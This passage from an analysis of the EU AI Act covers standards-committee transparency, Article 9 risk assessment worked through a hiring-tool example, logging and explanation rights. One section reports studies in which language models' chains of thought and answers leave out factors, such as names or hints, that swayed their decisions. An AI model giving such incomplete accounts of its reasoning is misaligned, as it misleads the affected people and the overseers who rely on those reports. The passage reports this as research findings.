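The survey can't establish whether most of the committee comes from industry. According to ETUC, 146 of 195 eligible participants responded, and the sample may not be representative. If 74 respondents, just over half, came from outside industry, outsiders would make up between 38% of the whole committee (if the 49 who did not respond all came from industry) and 63% (if none did). "Independents" may also include consultants with corporate clients, which is why the complainant wants consultants to disclose whom they work for. And a headcount is a poor measure of influence, because a large company can pay someone to attend every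 meeting and redraft every clause.

Groups outside industry do have positions in the committee. Small Business Standards, which represents small firms, leads the working group responsible for risk management, quality management and conformity assessment. The trade union confederation leads the task group on inclusiveness. CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026) reports that the consumer organisation ANEC has experts in all the working groups and contributed to EN 18286 from the beginning. The EU helps to pay for this work through yearly operating grants, which average €1.37 million for ANEC and €366,000 for the trade unions, but the grants have to cover their standardisation work in every sector. The Commission concedes that such groups still struggle with the cost and length of the process.

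Outsiders cannot check the committee's balance expert by expert. Its online platform shows which national body appointed each expert but not who employs them. When participants pass on information that is not in the official minutes, the code of conduct forbids them to reveal one another's identity or affiliation without consent. The Commission says it holds no official figures on who the experts work for. The claim that industry dominates the committee is the weakest part of the complainant's argument, partly because the information that could prove or refute it is secret.

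### Paywalls and closed meetings

Standards bodies earn money by selling standards, so for a long time people often had to pay to read rules with legal effect. Carl Malamud, an American campaigner for free access to legal texts, challenged this. His organisation, Public.Resource.Org, and the Irish group Right to Know asked the Commission for four harmonised standards, mostly on toy safety. The Commission refused, but in March 2024 the Court of Justice ruled that there was an overriding public interest in disclosing the standards because they form part of EU law.

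The Commission itself interprets that judgment to mean that a standard becomes part of EU law when the Official Journal cites it. The Journal cited EN 18286 in October 2026, so the Commission should now have to disclose the standard to anyone who asks, even though standards shops sell it.

The judgment is less helpful to someone who wants to know how JTC 21 reached its decisions. CEN and CENELEC share working documents only with the bodies that take part. The Commission argues that the ruling doesn't cover drafts, minutes and agendas because they have no legal effect, and that releasing them would damage the standards bodies' commercial interests. The European Ombudsman points out in a letter of April 2026, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, that the Court took no position on minutes, agendas or lists of participants. The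 public can therefore demand access to a standard once the choices in it are final, but has no settled right to see who argued for them.

Corporate Europe Observatory proposed that standards committees follow rules like those for the Commission's own expert groups, which cover conflicts of interest, membership and openness. The Commission replied that a ban on conflicts of interest would exclude every firm that provides AI, along with its expertise. That is a fair objection to a ban, but it doesn't justify keeping names and minutes secret. The Commission said only that someone would have to assess how publishing them would affect CEN and CENELEC's business model.

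The Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, closed the case on 25 November 2026 and found no maladministration (decision summary, European Ombudsman, *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability*, 2026). She accepted that the Commission holds the standards bodies accountable, reviews the substance of their work and is trying to bring in more of civil society. But she made a series of non-binding suggestions and encouraged the Commission to use the means it has to get the standards bodies to open up their procedures. Her office publicised the request two days later (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

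The Commission has proposed a new regulation on European standardisation. It includes new requirements on transparency and inclusivity, according to *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012*, Adach's (2026) analysis for the open-source group OpenForum Europe. Parliament and the member states still have to agree on the proposal, and JTC 21 will probably have written most of the first AI standards under the present rules before they do.

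## Risk assessment and the question of acceptable risk

Article 9 of the AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to reduce the systems' risks until the residual risk, the risk that remains after protective measures, is acceptable. Neither the Act nor the draft standard for Article 9 defines how much risk is acceptable.

### The duties in Article 9

Under the European Commission's consolidated text, the provider must identify the known and reasonably foreseeable risks that the system poses to health, safety and fundamental rights when used as intended. It must then estimate and evaluate the risks, including those from reasonably foreseeable use outside the system's intended purpose. Once the system is on sale, the provider must also evaluate any new risks it finds in the data it collects.

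Article 9 covers only risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through design, development or technical information. A recruiter's dislike of older applicants is mainly the employer's problem, but if the tool gives those applicants low scores that seem to justify the dislike, the provider has to deal with it.

The provider should first design the system to remove or reduce risks as far as technically feasible. It should then add protective measures against the risks it can't remove, and give deployers information and, where appropriate, training. It must also test the system before sale and consider whether it is likely to harm children or other vulnerable groups.

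Article 9 requires both the residual risk from each hazard and the overall residual risk to be acceptable, but it doesn't specify who judges this. For a recruitment tool, the provider judges the risk of its own product.

### A procedure from medical devices

The draft standard for Article 9, prEN 18228, went out to public enquiry in May 2026. CEN-CENELEC's *European standards supporting the AI Act* gives the end of July as the deadline for comments, but DIN, Germany's standards institute, took comments until 11 November, according to its *AI Risk Management* (2026), and charges at least €173.40 for a copy of the draft. The free sample, CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), contains the scope, the contents list and some of the definitions. iTeh Standards' sales page, *AI Risk Management*, has more of the definitions and lists 30 March 2027 as the publication date.

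The draft's risk management procedure has the same stages, under nearly the same headings, as ISO 14971, the international standard that makers of pacemakers and infusion pumps use to manage risk. These stages are risk analysis, risk evaluation, risk control, overall residual risk, a final review and monitoring after sale. The draft takes its definition of the risk management file (the collected records of the whole process) from ISO 14971, and most of its other risk terms from two ISO/IEC guides, one on safety standards in general and one on medical devices. Its position on acceptable risk also comes from ISO 14971, which requires manufacturers to set objective criteria but doesn't specify the levels. The draft does the same for providers.

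The drafters extended "harm" to cover fundamental rights, added a chapter on testing and wrote separate clauses on how to set the criteria for acceptable risk. They also seem to have dropped the ISO 14971 step that lets a manufacturer weigh a risk that fails its criteria against the medical benefit, as the draft's contents list has no heading for it. Leaving it out may be better, because a patient gets both the risk and the benefit of a pacemaker, whereas the benefits of a hiring tool go largely to the employer and the risks to the applicants.

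### The applicant-scoring tool, step by step

The provider of the applicant-scoring tool would start with the tool's intended purpose, which is scoring applications for office jobs to help recruiters decide whom to interview. Foreseeable misuse includes a busy recruiter opening only the top-ranked applications, or a manager using the scores to decide whom to promote.

Next, the provider looks for hazards, or potential sources of harm. Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026), in *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, worked with staff at the Italian bank Intesa Sanpaolo to turn Articles 9 to 15 and Annex IV into 488 questions for providers of such tools. One question is which known risks to health, safety or fundamental rights may arise in intended use, and they suggest simulated applicants with varied profiles as one source of evidence. Suppose the provider writes pairs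 of applications that are identical except that one applicant has taken a year of parental leave. The hazard it finds is that the tool often penalises the gap by treating the year as missing experience.

A risk scenario is roughly the chain of events that leads from the hazard to harm. Here, an applicant lists the leave, the tool lowers the score, and the recruiter doesn't notice. The hazardous situation is one in which someone is exposed to the hazard, such as when a parent's application goes through the tool. The harm is that the parent doesn't get an interview. This may also be indirect sex discrimination, since more women than men take long parental leave.

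The provider needs numbers to estimate the risk. Suppose 600 of the 10,000 applicants a year have taken such leave, and the tool gives 25% of them, or 150 people, a clearly lower score than they deserve. Recruiters notice and correct 60 of these scores. Of the other 90 applicants, 30 would have got an interview if the tool had scored them correctly.

The provider also needs a scale. This one is invented:

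| Level | Probability: share of people harmed in a year | Severity |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Below 0.1% | Brief inconvenience, such as a late reply |
| 2 | 0.1% to 1% | A setback the applicant can soon repair |
| 3 | 1% to 10% | A lost opportunity, such as a job interview |
| 4 | Above 10% | Lasting damage to health, livelihood or dignity |

As its acceptability criterion, the provider decides in advance to multiply the two levels and accept any risk that comes to 4 or less.

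In the evaluation step, the provider compares the estimate with the criterion. A lost interview has severity 3. Thirty applicants out of 10,000 is 0.3%, which is probability level 2. Multiplying the two gives 6, so the provider has to act.

The provider could tell recruiters in the instructions to watch for parental leave, or make the tool flag every application with a gap. Both measures rely on recruiters, who missed 90 of the 150 wrong scores. The draft sets out a hierarchy of risk controls, and Article 9 puts design changes first. The provider therefore makes the tool add up months of relevant experience and ignore the gaps between them. In new tests, the tool underrates only 2.5% of leave-takers, or 15 a year. If recruiters still correct 40% of these scores, and a third of the uncorrected ones would otherwise have led to an interview, three applicants a year miss an interview. That is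 0.03% of all applicants, or level 1. The result is 3, so the provider can accept the residual risk.

But it could just as easily have counted only the people exposed to the hazard:

| People counted | Before the redesign | After the redesign |
|---|---|---|
| All 10,000 applicants | 0.3%, result 6 | 0.03%, result 3 (acceptable) |
| The 600 leave-takers | 5%, result 9 | 0.5%, result 6 (not acceptable) |

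Article 9 doesn't specify which group to count. Counting only people who took leave seems more honest, because this hazard doesn't endanger anyone else.

The provider must also judge the overall residual risk. Suppose the tool has ten other hazards that each cause three applicants a year to lose an interview. All 11 hazards pass when the provider counts every applicant, but together they cause up to 33 people a year to lose an interview, more than the 30 that first led the provider to act. The draft has a separate clause on setting criteria for the overall risk.

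After sale, the provider collects and reviews information and acts on it. If the tool runs on another company's language model, an update to that model could bring the penalty back. Punzi and colleagues suggest version control and automatic alerts when a measure of bias crosses a limit. They also describe a problem that better monitoring won't solve: the Act requires the model's maker to give the authorities a detailed account of its design and training, but to give firms that build on the model only high-level documentation. The Act calls for written agreements between the two firms to fill the gap, but the provider of the hiring tool remains responsible for a component it may be unable to examine.

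### How the method changes the answer

Gasiola, Cen and Zufall (2026), in *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act*, use the term "risk hacking" for choosing whichever interpretation of risk gives the most convenient result. One example would be counting all applicants instead of only those who had taken leave. The result also depends on the period. If three applicants a year lose an interview on average, a particular applicant has a 0.03% chance of losing one, but the chance that at least one applicant does in a given year is about 95%.

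A provider can also gain by testing too little. If it tests 100 pairs of applications and finds no penalty, the simplest estimate of the probability is zero, but at the usual 95% confidence level the true rate could still be as high as almost 3%, which would affect up to 18 of the 600 leave-takers. The provider would need about 3,000 tests with no penalty to lower that upper limit to 0.1%. A cautious regulator could require firms to use the upper limit. Gasiola and colleagues recommend asking for estimates under several interpretations.

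Multiplying the levels can also let a provider accept a serious harm. A harm with severity 4 and a probability just under 0.1% scores 4, so the provider in the example could accept it, even though nearly ten applicants a year would suffer lasting damage. The levels are also only ranks, so severity 4 isn't measurably twice as bad as severity 2. According to a note in the draft, as reproduced by iTeh Standards, the draft's definition of severity doesn't imply a numerical measure.

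Gasiola and colleagues think a severity-first approach fits the Act better. The assessor asks how bad the harm would be, and considers its probability only if the harm is bad enough. They cite the Act's ban on live facial recognition by police in public places, which has exceptions but doesn't depend on how likely the harm is. The ban is decent evidence of how legislators sorted systems into classes, but weaker evidence of how a provider should judge a residual risk under Article 9, where the harm was already serious enough to put the system in the high-risk class.

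### Who should decide what is acceptable

The draft requires providers to set objective acceptability criteria "but does not specify acceptable risk levels". A reasonable argument for this is that one standard has to cover exam grading, credit scoring, border control and thousands of other uses. A limit of one wrong result in 1,000 might be too strict for software that marks essays and too lax for software that decides where to send ambulances. The general arguments for process requirements also apply, since the provider usually knows its system better than a committee does and the technology changes quickly.

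The draft puts some limits on the provider's freedom. Its clauses cover the provider's policy for setting criteria and how to set and update them, and an annex covers objective evidence. It defines an acceptable risk as one accepted in its context "based on the current values of society", so the provider isn't supposed to judge acceptability by its own appetite for risk. A note describes consultation as a useful way to take different views into account when defining the criteria.

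But the provider still decides what society's values are. It could build the tool, find that three applicants in 10,000 lose an interview because of it, and then adopt a criterion that this result meets. Article 9 requires the provider to define its thresholds before testing, so it cannot wait for the official results, but by then a firm knows roughly how its prototype performs. A stricter competitor might keep an equally accurate tool off the market, and applicants would have no way of knowing which kind of firm had scored them.

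A similar dispute arose over ISO 14971. EU law on medical devices requires manufacturers to reduce risks as far as possible, and the standard's 2012 European edition included a warning that they couldn't stop reducing a risk just because it met their own criteria. Article 9 uses a comparable phrase, "as far as technically feasible". On a strict reading, the provider of the hiring tool must reduce three lost interviews to two if a better design can do it, even if three already meets its criterion.

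Fraser and Bello y Villarino (2024), in *Acceptable Risks in Europe's Proposed AI Act*, called the approach in the Commission's original proposal unworkable. They wanted the law to consider what is reasonable and to take account of costs and benefits, with more involvement from stakeholders and more guidance from regulators. The final text partly does this by covering only risks that a provider can "reasonably" reduce, but the guidance is still missing. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research institute, doubts that either the Act or its standards will settle the hard legal and political questions that the requirements raise.

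For all but the lowest-risk medical devices in the EU, an outside body also checks the manufacturer's risk management before sale, a safeguard that hiring tools lack. Letting a firm set its own criteria is less worrying when someone independent can object to them before the product is sold. The developers of the most capable AI models also set their own risk thresholds, for much larger harms.

EU law does set acceptable levels of risk in some fields. *Risk acceptance criteria*, from the EU's rail agency (ERA), defines such criteria as the terms for deciding that a risk is low enough to need no immediate further reduction. The rail regulation behind that definition includes numerical targets for technical failures. For example, where a failure could directly cause an accident with many deaths, the target is at most one failure per billion operating hours. Such a figure is easier to agree on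 for a train's brakes than for an AI system, because brakes do one job and fail in ways that engineers can count.

The variety of AI systems is a good argument against setting one acceptable level of risk for all of them, but it hardly applies to setting a level for a single use. A regulator could set a maximum error rate for recruitment tools, or a maximum difference in error rates between groups, and deal with exam grading separately.

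### Whether harm to a right has a probability and a severity

ISO 14971 mostly deals with injuries, while the draft extends "harm" to any interference with a fundamental right. According to *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026), no other standard for this family of EU product laws has to cover fundamental rights. This requirement creates new problems for the bodies that assess products, which are used to checking things like electrical safety.

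The draft defines interference as an impairment of the protection that a right provides, so it can occur without the person losing anything. Looking at someone's private data without consent is an interference even if nothing comes of it and the victim never finds out. After the hiring tool's redesign, nine leave-takers a year still get a score that is too low. Six of them would not have got an interview anyway, but the tool has arguably treated all nine unequally, so all nine count. Nine out of 600 is 1.5%, which is probability level 3, and the result goes back up to 9 if the severity stays at 3.

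Some lawyers object to the idea of an acceptable risk to fundamental rights. *How the EU can achieve legally trustworthy AI* (Smuha et al., 2021) criticised the Commission's proposal for not treating these rights as claims with a special status. It argued that anyone who interferes with a right must show that the interference is necessary and proportionate for a narrow purpose, and that a low probability of interference is not enough. For example, an employer who rejected one woman out of 600 because she had a child could not defend the decision by pointing to the other 599.

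d.pia.lab (2025), a group of researchers at a Brussels university, told the Commission that it remains unclear what Article 9 means by a risk to fundamental rights. They asked for examples and a more detailed method for assessing how far a system interferes with a right.

Gasiola and colleagues think rights and measurement are compatible. Courts already compare the severity of interferences when they weigh one right against another, so a rough ranking exists even without a unit of measurement. Courts sometimes also put a monetary value on an interference. In *Bindl*, an EU court ordered the Commission to pay €400 to a person whose data it had unlawfully transferred outside the EU. But that sum compensated the victim after the event, and the judgment does not permit unlawful transfers in exchange for €400 each.

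A provider can estimate how often leave-takers get a wrong score, and it can run enough paired tests to make the estimate quite precise. It can also defend ranking a lost interview as more serious than a late reply. The objection succeeds against the last step, where the provider concludes from a low number that the risk is acceptable. To reach that conclusion, the provider also needs a reason why the remaining interference is justified, such as evidence that no workable design would reduce it further.

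The draft may go in this direction. It distinguishes absolute rights, which nobody may limit even in an emergency, from qualified rights, where the law permits interference under certain conditions. It also has a category for rights that private firms have an enhanced legal duty to protect, for example under discrimination law. Annex C has parts on how protection varies between rights and on setting acceptability criteria for interferences, but the free sample includes only their headings.

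For a qualified right, the criteria could include the legal conditions for interfering with it. For an absolute right, no interference could be acceptable, but that doesn't settle what a provider should do about a one-in-a-million chance of interference. Annex C is about five pages long and "informative", which in a standard means guidance, so a provider could ignore it and still follow the standard.

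### What other methods make an organisation write down

Article 9 binds providers, but Article 27 requires some deployers to do their own assessment, called a fundamental rights impact assessment. This duty applies to public bodies, private firms that provide public services, and deployers of certain other systems, such as those for credit scoring (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 27*). A private employer that buys the applicant-scoring tool doesn't have to do one, but a city council that buys the same tool does.

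*Foundations for Risk Assessment of AI in Protecting Fundamental Rights* (2025) singles out the specific risks of harm to the people affected as a crucial part of this assessment. The council would have to name the penalty for parental leave if it knew about it, which would depend largely on what the provider had disclosed. It would not have to quantify the risk or declare it acceptable.

The council must send the results to the market surveillance authority on a standard template (Mishcon de Reya, *Article 27*). *Article 27*, as amended in 2026, lets the council refer to or reuse parts of the impact assessment it has already done under data protection law. This saves work, but a council could end up copying answers about data security into a document about discrimination. ENNHRI (2025), the network of Europe's national human rights institutions, asked the Commission to publish fuller guidance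 alongside the template.

HUDERIA is a voluntary method that the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, adopted in 2024. It divides severity into scale (how grave the harm is), scope (how many people it affects) and reversibility, and treats probability separately. An assessor would have to record that a lost interview is hard to reverse, because someone else has the job by the time anyone notices the error. Consultation with affected people is one of HUDERIA's four main parts.

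The AI Risk Management Framework, which the US standards agency NIST published in 2023, is also voluntary. Its four functions are govern, map, measure and manage. The framework doesn't prescribe a risk tolerance, but organisations that follow it document their own, along with the risks they can't or won't measure. Documenting unmeasured risks would be a useful addition to the EU draft if the draft doesn't already require it. Buscemi and colleagues point out that the framework isn't aligned with the EU's legal duties. *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (2026), a classification of risks for AI auditors, criticises what appears to be the same framework for guiding organisations through managing risks without specifying which ones.

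| Method | Who uses it | What they write down | Who decides what is acceptable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 9 and prEN 18228 | Providers of high-risk systems | Hazards and scenarios, probability and severity, criteria, controls, test results, residual risk | The provider |
| Article 27 | Public bodies and some other deployers | How, how long and how often they will use the system, groups affected, specific risks, oversight, plans for complaints and harm | Nobody has to |
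| HUDERIA | Any organisation that chooses to | Context, consultation, scale, scope, reversibility, probability, mitigation plan | The organisation |
| NIST framework | Any organisation that chooses to | Purpose, risk tolerance, likelihood and size of impacts, unmeasured risks, residual risk | The organisation |

None of these methods sets a maximum level of risk. Canada's government did at least set the points and thresholds in its questionnaire itself, but they determine which safeguards a system needs, not whether it may go ahead. Colorado dropped the requirement for impact assessments in its 2024 law before anyone had to do one.

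### The quality of completed assessments

Nobody can yet evaluate assessments done under a binding Article 9 or Article 27, because neither duty applies yet. The closest European evidence comes from the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA, 2025), which interviewed providers, deployers and experts in Germany, Ireland, the Netherlands, Spain and Sweden. Agence Europe's *European Union Agency for Fundamental Rights calls for better assessment of impact* reports that there were 38 interviews covering five fields, including employment. FRA concluded that many people working on high-risk AI don't know how to assess or reduce risks to fundamental rights systematically. The sample is small, and interviews show what people know rather than how good their documents are.

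In 2024 the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reviewed the AI risk assessments that agencies had completed for critical infrastructure such as energy and finance. It found that none had fully evaluated the level of risk, because none had a measure that combined the size of the harm with its probability. Without such a measure, the agencies couldn't fully match their countermeasures to their risks. The office recommended that the Department of Homeland Security improve its guidance.

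Those agencies had only 90 days for their first assessments, which covered whole sectors. A provider with a single product and a year to prepare should do better. But the agencies failed to estimate probability and severity together, and the AI Act defines risk as the combination of the two. Most of them were also assessing physical or financial harms, which are easier to measure than discrimination.

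## Transparency for operators and for the people affected

Once a provider has assessed its tool's risks, several transparency duties require it to share some of what it knows. The employer that buys the applicant-scoring tool gets instructions for use, an investigator gets a log of what the tool did, and the applicant gets a notice that the employer uses AI and can ask for an explanation of the decision.

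### Instructions for the employer

Article 13 requires the provider to design the tool so that the employer can interpret its scores and use them appropriately. The provider must also supply instructions. The list of contents in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 13*, the Commission's online copy of the current text, includes:

- the tool's intended purpose
- the accuracy the provider found in testing, the metric it used, and anything that could change the result in practice
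- known or foreseeable circumstances, including misuse, that could put health, safety or fundamental rights at risk
- "when appropriate", how well the tool performs for particular groups
- "where applicable", what the tool can do to help explain its output
- the oversight measures, including any aids for interpreting scores
- maintenance, updates, and how to collect and read the logs

The qualifiers in Article 13 affect which figures the employer sees. Suppose that, before the redesign, the tool gives 200 of the 10,000 applicants a badly wrong score, and that 150 of them are among the 600 who took parental leave. The provider can truthfully state an accuracy of 98%, although accuracy is 75% for applicants who took leave and 99.5% for everyone else.

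A provider that has found the penalty must describe it, because the item on risks isn't qualified by the word "appropriate". The provider could still argue that it isn't "appropriate" to print the 75%. A provider that never tested applications with parental leave would have to argue that nobody could have foreseen the problem.

### Logs for the investigator

*Article 12* requires a high-risk system to be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The logs must help people spot risks and substantial changes to the system, monitor it after sale, and monitor its daily operation. The Act specifies minimum contents only for systems that identify people remotely by their bodily features. Those logs must show when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, which input produced a match, and who verified the result. Providers of other high-risk systems, such as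 recruitment tools, have to work out for themselves what to record.

CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), the May draft of the logging standard prEN 18229-1, groups events under much the same purposes. It sets requirements for how providers identify the events to log and requires them to keep reassessing their choice. It also covers storage, retention, protection and privacy. The draft seems to be mostly another process requirement.

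For the applicant-scoring tool, a useful log entry would contain the time, the version of the tool, the application as the tool received it, the score, and the recruiter's decision. Without the version and the application, nobody can rerun the case.

Providers and deployers must each keep the logs they control, according to *Obligations of providers and deployers*. Deployers must keep them for a period that suits the system's purpose and for at least six months, which is short for a dispute. If a hiring tool scores an application on 10 January, an employer that keeps logs for the minimum period can delete the entry on 10 July. If the applicant learns the decision in March, spends two months asking for an explanation and complains to an authority in June, the authority has only a few weeks to secure the evidence. Data protection law can also require the employer to delete the logs sooner,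 because they contain personal data.

*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that many serious failures come from breakdowns in how people delegate to a system and oversee it, which even complete records of inputs, outputs and errors don't capture. For example, a hiring tool's log might show that the tool produced a score at 10:02 and that the recruiter rejected the applicant at 10:03, but not whether the recruiter read the application.

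### Notice that AI is in use

Unlike Articles 12 and 13, Article 50 already applies, and has done since 2 August 2026. It contains four duties:

| Situation | Who must act | What the duty produces | Main exception |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI interacts directly with people, as a chatbot does | Provider | Notice that they are dealing with AI | This is obvious |
| AI generates text, images, audio or video | Provider | A machine-readable mark in the output | Standard editing |
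| A system recognises emotions or sorts people by bodily features | Deployer | Notice to the people exposed to it | Lawful use against crime |
| Deepfakes, or AI-written text that informs the public on matters of public interest | Deployer | A disclosure people can see or hear | Text that a person has reviewed and someone takes editorial responsibility for |

The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* states that providers of generative AI systems already on the market had until 2 December 2026 to start marking output as AI-generated. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

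None of these duties covers the applicant-scoring tool. The first comes closest, but the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) says it applies only where there is a direct, two-way exchange. The guidelines exclude decision-support software that runs in the background and only shows its user a result. They cover an AI agent that emails applicants to arrange interviews, and the agent must disclose that it is an AI and for whom it is acting.

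Under the AI Act, applicants already have a right to know that software is arranging their interview, but not yet that software scored their application. The duty to tell them about the scoring is in Article 26, which lawmakers postponed along with the other high-risk rules. Data protection law already requires a notice if the software makes the decision alone.

### The right to an explanation

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, restricts decisions that software makes alone and that have legal or similarly significant effects on someone. Article 15 entitles that person to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

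The leading ruling on this phrase is the Court of Justice's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone company had refused an Austrian customer a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet rated her not creditworthy. The agency told her that it had given certain data about her equal weight, and sent her a score that suggested very good credit. A Vienna court appointed an expert, who thought she also needed the data, the formula, the value the agency had assigned to her for each factor, and a list of scores from the six months before and after hers so that she could check the agency's answer.

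The Court of Justice ruled that she had a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data, in a form she could understand and use to contest the decision. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed account of every step would meet this requirement. The Court suggested that, for a credit profile, it could be enough to tell her how far different data would have changed the result. A firm that claims trade secrecy must show the material to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the person may see.

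This right applies only to automated decisions, so it does not cover a decision that a recruiter really makes. In an earlier case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, however, the Court held that a score can itself be the automated decision if the firm that receives it relies on it heavily.

The AI Act covers more cases in which a person makes the final decision. The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86* covers systems in most of the Annex III areas. It applies when a deployer bases a significant decision on a system's output and the affected person thinks the decision has harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must then explain the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision.

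Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation only where other EU law doesn't provide one. AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, has published an argument that this makes Article 86 secondary to the GDPR. That is less of a problem in recruitment, where a person often makes the final choice, so the GDPR's rules on solely automated decisions may not apply. It is unclear when applicants can use the right. An annotated copy of *Article 86* gives the original start date of 2 August 2026, but the right covers only high-risk systems, and the rules for those systems don't apply until December 2027. Colorado's law will also require a notice after an adverse decision.

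### A letter to a rejected applicant

Suppose the employer sends this explanation to someone who applied for a payroll job:

> We use software that scores applications from 0 to 100 against the job description. It used the work history, qualifications and skills in your CV, but not your name, age or sex. You scored 58, and we rarely interview anyone who scores below 71. A recruiter saw your score, read your application and decided not to invite you. The main reason was experience. The software counted two years of payroll work; with four years you would have scored 74. You can ask us for a copy of your data, correct it, or ask us to reconsider.

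| Rule | Would the letter satisfy it? |
|---|---|
| Article 50 | The rule doesn't cover the tool |
| Article 26 | It contains the required notice but probably comes too late; a line in the job advertisement would be safer |
| Article 86 | Probably, as it gives the tool's role and the main reason, though it is vague about how much the score influenced the recruiter |
| GDPR Article 15 | Probably, if the rule applies, because the letter names the data and shows how a change would alter the result |
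| Articles 12 and 13 | These don't concern letters to applicants, but the employer would need the provider's instructions to write the letter and the log to check it |

A letter that said only that other candidates were a better match would probably fail both Article 86 and the GDPR.

The sample letter must also be true, since the Court asked for the principles "actually applied". The employer cannot easily verify that experience was the main reason or that the applicant's name played no part, and probably got both statements from the tool or its provider.

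### Methods that disagree about the same prediction

Software that explains a score usually ranks the features of the input by how much they contributed. Two of the most common methods are LIME and SHAP. With LIME, an analyst makes many small changes to the input, records how the score changes, and fits a simple formula to the results. With SHAP, the analyst starts from a comparison case, swaps in the applicant's features in different orders, and averages how much each one changes the score.

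The result can depend on the comparison even when everyone knows exactly how the model works. For example, a tool might award 10 points per year of experience and 6 per level of qualification. A rejected applicant with two years of experience and a level 1 qualification scores 26 points.

| Compared with | Their score | Gap due to experience | Gap due to qualifications |
|---|---|---|---|
| An invited applicant with 5 years, level 2 | 62 | 30 | 6 |
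| An invited applicant with 3 years, level 5 | 60 | 10 | 24 |

The main reason for the rejection is experience in the first comparison and qualifications in the second. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (2026) makes the same point about reasons for refusing credit. Contributions that add up exactly to the gap in scores don't show that the lender picked the right approved applicant for the comparison.

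With real models, explanation methods often disagree. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han and colleagues, 2022) applied six methods to models trained on four datasets. One model was a neural network that rated defendants' risk of reoffending from seven features. For 10 of the 15 pairs of methods, the two rankings of those features were negatively correlated for some defendants. On news articles, most pairs put fewer than a tenth of the 11 most important words in the same position. LIME and a version of SHAP agreed closely on images, sharing about 95% of the top features, but a CV is much more like a news article than an image.

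Krishna and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists, 21 of whom had encountered disagreements between explanation methods at work. In 86% of responses to a separate study, participants either settled such disagreements arbitrarily, for example by choosing a favourite method, or did not know how to settle them.

More recent results from credit scoring show milder disagreement between explanation methods, but it is still a problem for anyone who has to state a main reason. In *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026), LIME and SHAP shared eight of their ten most important features across a whole model, but the feature that LIME ranked first came eleventh under SHAP.

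Using only one explanation method doesn't remove the problem. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) used SHAP throughout and compared different models that made the same prediction about the same case. In 76.8% of 93,510 comparisons, at least one of the top three features differed. SHAP may be right about both models, since two models can reach the same answer in different ways. But a provider could then update the applicant-scoring tool and change the reason in the letter without changing the decision.

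A dishonest provider could use explanations to hide a model's bias. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) cites earlier work showing that someone can build a biased model whose LIME and SHAP explanations look harmless.

### What language models leave out of their reasons

A tool built on a language model can generate an explanation for its output in ordinary sentences. Many models also produce a chain of thought, which is reasoning written before the answer. This text may not accurately describe how the model reached its decision, though readers can easily take it that way.

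Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, tested this with seven models from 2025. They paired CVs with job descriptions, 1,336 pairs in all, and asked each model whether to interview the candidate. They made two versions of each CV that differed in one detail, such as a first name. They counted a factor as an unmentioned bias if it shifted decisions significantly and the model cited it in no more than 30% of the cases where the decision flipped.

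All seven models had at least one such bias in hiring. The effects ranged from about 2.7 to 5.1 percentage points and mostly favoured women and candidates whose names suggested they were Black. If half of the applicant-scoring tool's 10,000 applicants were men, a 3-point effect would mean men got about 150 fewer interviews a year. In a similar test on loans, one model approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 points more often. Where the decision changed, only 12.4% of its responses cited religion. The rest described the same debts as either too high or manageable.

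These results have limits. In many other cases the models did cite the factor, and about a third of the effects had 95% confidence intervals that included zero. Newer models may also behave differently. *Before a Human Reads the Name* (2026) reviews earlier studies with conflicting results, so an employer cannot assume that a bias will always favour the same groups. One study found differences of up to 12 points in favour of Black and female candidates. In another, a GPT model scored about 361,000 CVs and gave higher scores to women but lower ones to Black men.

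The final answer may leave out even more than the chain of thought. *Lie to Me* (2026) examined whether reasoning models from several developers acknowledged hints that had influenced their answers. The models often showed awareness of a hint in their reasoning but left it out of the answer. The size of this gap is uncertain because the study measured it by matching keywords. An applicant would normally see only text based on the answer.

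*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) defends the reasons models state, arguing that a chain of thought can be incomplete without being false. When the researchers sampled more responses to the same question, the chance that at least one would mention the hint rose steadily, which suggests that the hint had shaped the reasoning even when it went unmentioned. The effect was strong for some kinds of hint and almost absent for others, and the software that checked for mentions found only 31% of them. Whether an explanation is incomplete or false matters to someone studying how models reason, but either kind can leave a rejected applicant unaware that her name counted against her.

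### Contesting a decision without seeing inside the model

An explanation can be useful even if it doesn't describe how the model works. Suppose the woman who received the letter has four years of payroll experience in two jobs. Neither she nor an investigator would need LIME, SHAP or a chain of thought to check what she was told. She can see that the software missed one of the jobs, and a payslip would prove it. The investigator could check the statement about her score by entering four years into the same version of the tool and seeing whether it produces 74.

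The Court of Justice tied the right to an explanation to the right to contest a decision. BEUC's *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a paper from the European consumer organisation, calls for Article 86 to be applied in the same way. The Austrian Sozialministerium's *Enlightenment 4.0 Business manual* (2025) points out that people often need an explanation before they can claim compensation or take legal action.

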